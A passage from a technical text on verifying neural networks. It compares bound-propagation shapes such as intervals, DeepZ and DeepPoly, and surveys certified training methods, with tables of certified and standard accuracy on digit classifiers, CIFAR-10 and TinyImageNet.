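| DeepZ | 4.5 | 13.5 | 54 |
| DeepPoly | 72 | 90 | 90 |

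With five varying inputs and 10% of neurons unstable, DeepZ passes 105 generators through the second layer and 905 through the tenth. If all 1,000 inputs vary and all neurons are unstable, it passes 10,000 through the tenth. DeepPoly's operation count barely changes, because full back-substitution multiplies matrices of the same size however many neurons are unstable.

These counts show how the work grows, but they don't predict which program runs faster. DeepPoly was the faster of the two on the fully connected classifiers of 2019, and zeros in convolutional layers can make both counts far too high.

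Analyses often run out of memory before they run out of time. Singh, Sarita and colleagues tested 32 networks, the largest of which was a convolutional photograph classifier. On that network, DeepPoly needed 21.3 GB for a batch of ten images in Neuton and 24.0 GB in auto_LiRPA. Without Neuton's compact storage of zeros and repeated weights, all eight analyses, including intervals, ran out of memory on it, even on a machine with 1 TB.

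### Choosing by inputs, depth and unstable neurons

The best way to split depends mainly on the number of inputs. With five or six inputs, as in the collision-avoidance and control networks, the verifier can cut the input region into millions of small boxes, so the number of boxes it can bound per second matters most. A fast domain is then often the better choice, unless it is so loose that the extra boxes it needs cancel out its speed. For images, the evidence favours linear bounds or zonotopes combined with ReLU splitting.

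In a deep network with ordinary training, intervals are rarely tight enough except for very small perturbations. With DeepPoly, greater depth mostly adds computation. For a network trained against attacks, back-substitution through a few layers may be enough and is worth testing.

ReluSplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while still computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to verify.

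A quick interval pass gives a first count of the neurons that may be unstable. If there are few, DeepZ or an exact method is practical. If there are thousands, the interval bounds may be too loose, so DeepPoly is worth trying before concluding that the problem is hard. NNV follows a similar order. It samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose star set, then a tighter one. It attempts exact analysis only when these fail and the network is small enough.

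## Training a network to suit a shape

So far the network has been fixed, and the verifier has had to find a shape that suits it. A developer who controls the training can instead train a network that a given shape encloses tightly, which researchers call certified training. The resulting networks are much easier to verify, but they make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### The loss over a whole region

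Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For an example with label k, classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss,

ln(1 + Σj≠k exp(yj − yk)),

where yj is the score of label j. The loss is close to 0 when score k is far above all others.

Certified training replaces each difference yj − yk in the loss with an upper bound that holds throughout the region around the example. The loss grows with each difference, so the loss computed from these bounds is at least as large as the loss at any point in the region. After each batch of examples, the training software uses the gradient of this computed loss to adjust the weights and reduce it. Two projects established the method in 2018. DiffAI, by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, trained networks with boxes and with hybrids of boxes and zonotopes, and Gowal and colleagues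 showed how effective plain interval bound propagation could be.

The clipping function from the section on intervals shows what this kind of training changes. Suppose a two-label classifier has the margin ½ + clip(x), where x lies in [0, 2] and clip(x) clips it to [0, 1]. The lowest margin is ½, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e^−½), or about 0.47.

- If the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ½, intervals give a lowest margin of −½ and a loss of 0.97.
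- If it computes 1.5 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), intervals give ½ and a loss of 0.47.

Both networks give the same answer on every input, so ordinary training does not favour either, but training on the interval loss favours the second.

Adversarial training also aims to reduce the worst loss in each region, but it uses a lower bound on that loss instead of an upper one. It searches the region for an input with a high loss and trains on that input. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255 (two steps on the usual 255-step colour scale), an adversarially trained network withstood a strong attack on 73.26% of the test images. A complete verifier, with up to 600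 seconds per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500.

### Looser shapes train better networks

Training with a tighter shape has usually produced worse networks, even though the loss is closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one small convolutional digit classifier with five different relaxations at ε = 0.3, and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of the share of images certified at each ε.

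| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation is a form of symbolic interval propagation. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the outputs. Intervals did best on five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP did slightly better on the other.

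Gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it trains with the tighter bounds, because the limits of the tighter shapes cannot explain these results. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so with any weights that interval training finds, hBox would certify at least as many images as intervals do. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

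### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of a relaxation. One is continuity, which means that a tiny change in the weights causes only a tiny change in the bounds. DeepPoly and CROWN lack it because they switch between two lower bounding lines for an unstable ReLU.

The toy network is exactly at such a switch, where DeepPoly's lower lines give a certified margin of 1 and CROWN's give −1. Adding any tiny positive constant to x3 and x4 makes DeepPoly switch to CROWN's lines, so the loss jumps from 0.31 to 1.31, although the true lowest margin is still 1. Just past the jump, gradient descent increases the constants further, even though reducing them slightly would restore the proof.

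hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) for x in [-1, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. As w approaches 1, the lower bound on the difference approaches −2. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, their expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Interval and DeepZ bounds never jump. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches 0 and to 0 as u approaches 0, so it meets the rules for stable neurons smoothly.

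DeepZ fails on the other property, sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. Shift the first layer's weights by a multiple δ of some fixed direction, and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For a one-neuron illustration, let the input of a ReLU range over [-1 + δ, 2 + δ], with δ small. Intervals bound the output by 0 and 2 + δ, which are both straight lines. DeepZ's lower bound is its slope times the lowest input,

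(2 + δ)(δ − 1)/3,

which is already quadratic. In the next layer, such expressions enter both the numerator and the denominator of new slopes. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula that Jovanović and colleagues derive allows degrees up to 60,000, while intervals stay at 1 for any depth. That is an upper limit, and real networks may come nowhere near it. But curves of high degree can have many local optima, and in one of their tests DeepZ's bound was tighter than the interval bound at every δ, yet gradient steps got stuck at a worse value.

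Among the five relaxations, only intervals are both continuous and insensitive. This fits the table, but five is a small sample, and the relaxations differ in other ways as well. A more controlled experiment altered only the intervals. Widening every interval by 1 at both ends before each ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 80.0% on the digit classifier. Widening by an amount that repeatedly climbs from 0 to 1 and then drops back to 0 gives tighter intervals but adds jumps. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with very many, so tightness helps as long as the jumps are rare.

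Flaws in a relaxation are easier to identify than to fix. If CROWN always used the lower line y = x for unstable ReLUs, it would no longer switch between lines, but a new jump would appear where u = 0. Also using y = x for ReLUs that are always off removes this jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than the original CROWN, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed intervals.

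### The price in ordinary accuracy

Interval training lowers a network's standard accuracy (its accuracy on unperturbed images) because keeping every box narrow through every layer severely restricts the weights. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, collect results for CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most recent work uses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training gives a standard accuracy of 67.49%, while their adversarially trained network reaches 88.67%. At 8/255, the figures are 48.51% and 73.55%.

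Newer methods keep the intervals but weaken their influence:

- SABR runs an attack and then passes a much smaller box, placed near the input that the attack found, through the network.
- TAPS passes the full box through the first part of the network and runs an attack inside the resulting box for the rest. The attack's underestimate partly offsets the intervals' overestimate.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(interval loss).

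In the first form of the clipping network, an attack can find the worst input, x = 0. With a fifth of the original radius, SABR's box is [0, 0.4]. ReLU(x − 1) is 0 on this box, so intervals give the correct lowest margin (½) and loss (0.47). MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9·0.47 + 0.1·0.97, or about 0.52.

These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case, so a low value proves nothing. That does no harm to soundness, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. For CIFAR-10, the standard and certified accuracies that Melis and colleagues list are:

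| Training method | 2/255: standard | 2/255: certified | 8/255: standard | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS (or its variant with small boxes) | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

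The last two methods, from De Palma and from Melis and colleagues, also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" that a verifier can hardly certify. CC-Dist trains the network to match the teacher's internal values, and AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities.

At the smaller ε, weakening the interval loss improved both standard and certified accuracy by a wide margin. At 8/255 it raised standard accuracy, but certified accuracy stayed at the level plain interval training had already reached. This limit may be partly due to ordinary ReLU networks, since SortNet, whose architecture prevents its outputs from changing faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

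The interval loss needs only a small weight, α. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α became too small.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and curves in the loss are the problem, one can also keep the tight shape and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, average the loss over small random changes to all the weights. This turns a jump into a steep but continuous slope and fills in narrow dips. They prove that the averaged loss has derivatives of every order. Very small random changes leave these obstacles in place, while very large ones flatten the loss so much that the optimiser has no slope to follow.

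This average cannot be computed exactly, but two methods approximate it. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves the weights towards the side with lower loss. It needs no derivatives of the bounds, but it takes hundreds of evaluations per step, and some runs lasted over a week on eight GPUs. RGS averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights, which only doubles the computation.

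On a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1, smoothing reversed the order of the shapes. The table gives certified accuracy, and the same complete verifier checked every network:

| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

The advantage also held on five-layer networks and against methods that mix in attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP on the same network. On a wider version, it certified 59.34% compared with 56.36%, and its standard accuracy was also two points higher. These results support the diagnosis of Jovanović and colleagues. They also agree with Baader and colleagues' conjecture that tighter relaxations would yield better networks once the optimisation problems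 were solved, because tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more networks.

RGS does not yet make DeepPoly the better choice in practice. Running DeepPoly at every training step on CNN-7 takes too much computation, and MTL-IBP on CNN-7 certifies more inputs than DeepPoly does on the smaller networks. At the larger perturbation size of 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified only 25.25% on the five-layer network, while plain intervals certified 29.12%. Starting from the weights of the interval-trained network raised DeepPoly's result to 29.25%, still below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations leave so many neurons unstable that only the strong restriction that interval training imposes keeps the network verifiable.

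### A loss of zero as a proof

Zonotopes are the basis of set-based training, developed by the group behind the verifier CORA. The training software passes a zonotope through the network and computes the loss from the whole output set. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use it to prove that a moving system, such as a vehicle, never enters an unsafe state. They train a network B that has to meet three conditions:

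- B is positive on every unsafe state.
- B is 0 or less on every starting state.
- Wherever B is 0, it decreases as the system moves.

A path from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to pass through a point where B is 0 and rising, which the last condition rules out.

Each condition has its own term in the loss. If l is the lower bound of B over all unsafe states, the first term is max(0, e − l), where e is a small positive constant. This term is 0 only if l is at least e, which proves the first condition. When the total loss reaches 0, all the conditions are proved and training ends. Earlier methods trained on sample points, ran a verifier, and started again whenever it found a violation.

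This works because the bounds are sound and the relevant region is known before training. But an image classifier has to be robust around images it has never seen, so it needs a verifier after training, whatever loss it was trained with. The 2026 competition included a benchmark for this step. The benchmark's classifiers share one architecture and were trained on single points, with intervals, or with set-based training. Its time limits are short to reward networks that a verifier can check quickly.

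### One shape to train, another to verify

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers from the 2026 competition on which α,β-CROWN timed out in 5% of cases. Ladner and colleagues give the results for each network, on 10,000 test images with the limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
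| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it may not be less robust. A network could be robust on any image where the verifier timed out. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network, and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrow one. A faster verifier could reverse the ranking without any change to the weights, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network.

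How much work remains for the verifier depends on how the network was trained. In Balauca and colleagues' tests at 2/255, the five-layer network trained with intervals alone had a certified accuracy of 45.36%. Its accuracy under attack was the same, so no images were left undecided. With MTL-IBP, certified accuracy was 53.81% and accuracy under attack was 55.18%. For De Palma's adversarially trained network, the gap between the two was about 70 points.

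The usual approach is to train with intervals and adversarial attacks, then verify with linear bounds and splitting. Loose bounds are enough for training, because the loss only has to move the weights in a good direction. Verification needs tight bounds, but the weights are fixed by then, so it does not matter if small weight changes would make those bounds jump. Training on intervals alone makes sense if the final check must be very fast, such as a single interval pass.

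A tighter verifier also helps less on networks trained to be easy to bound. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares α,β-CROWN with a verifier that uses curved constraints. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP, both verifiers certified 39.5% of 200 images at 2/255, the same share that withstood attack. Certified training can leave fewer ReLUs unstable, which favours verifiers that split them.
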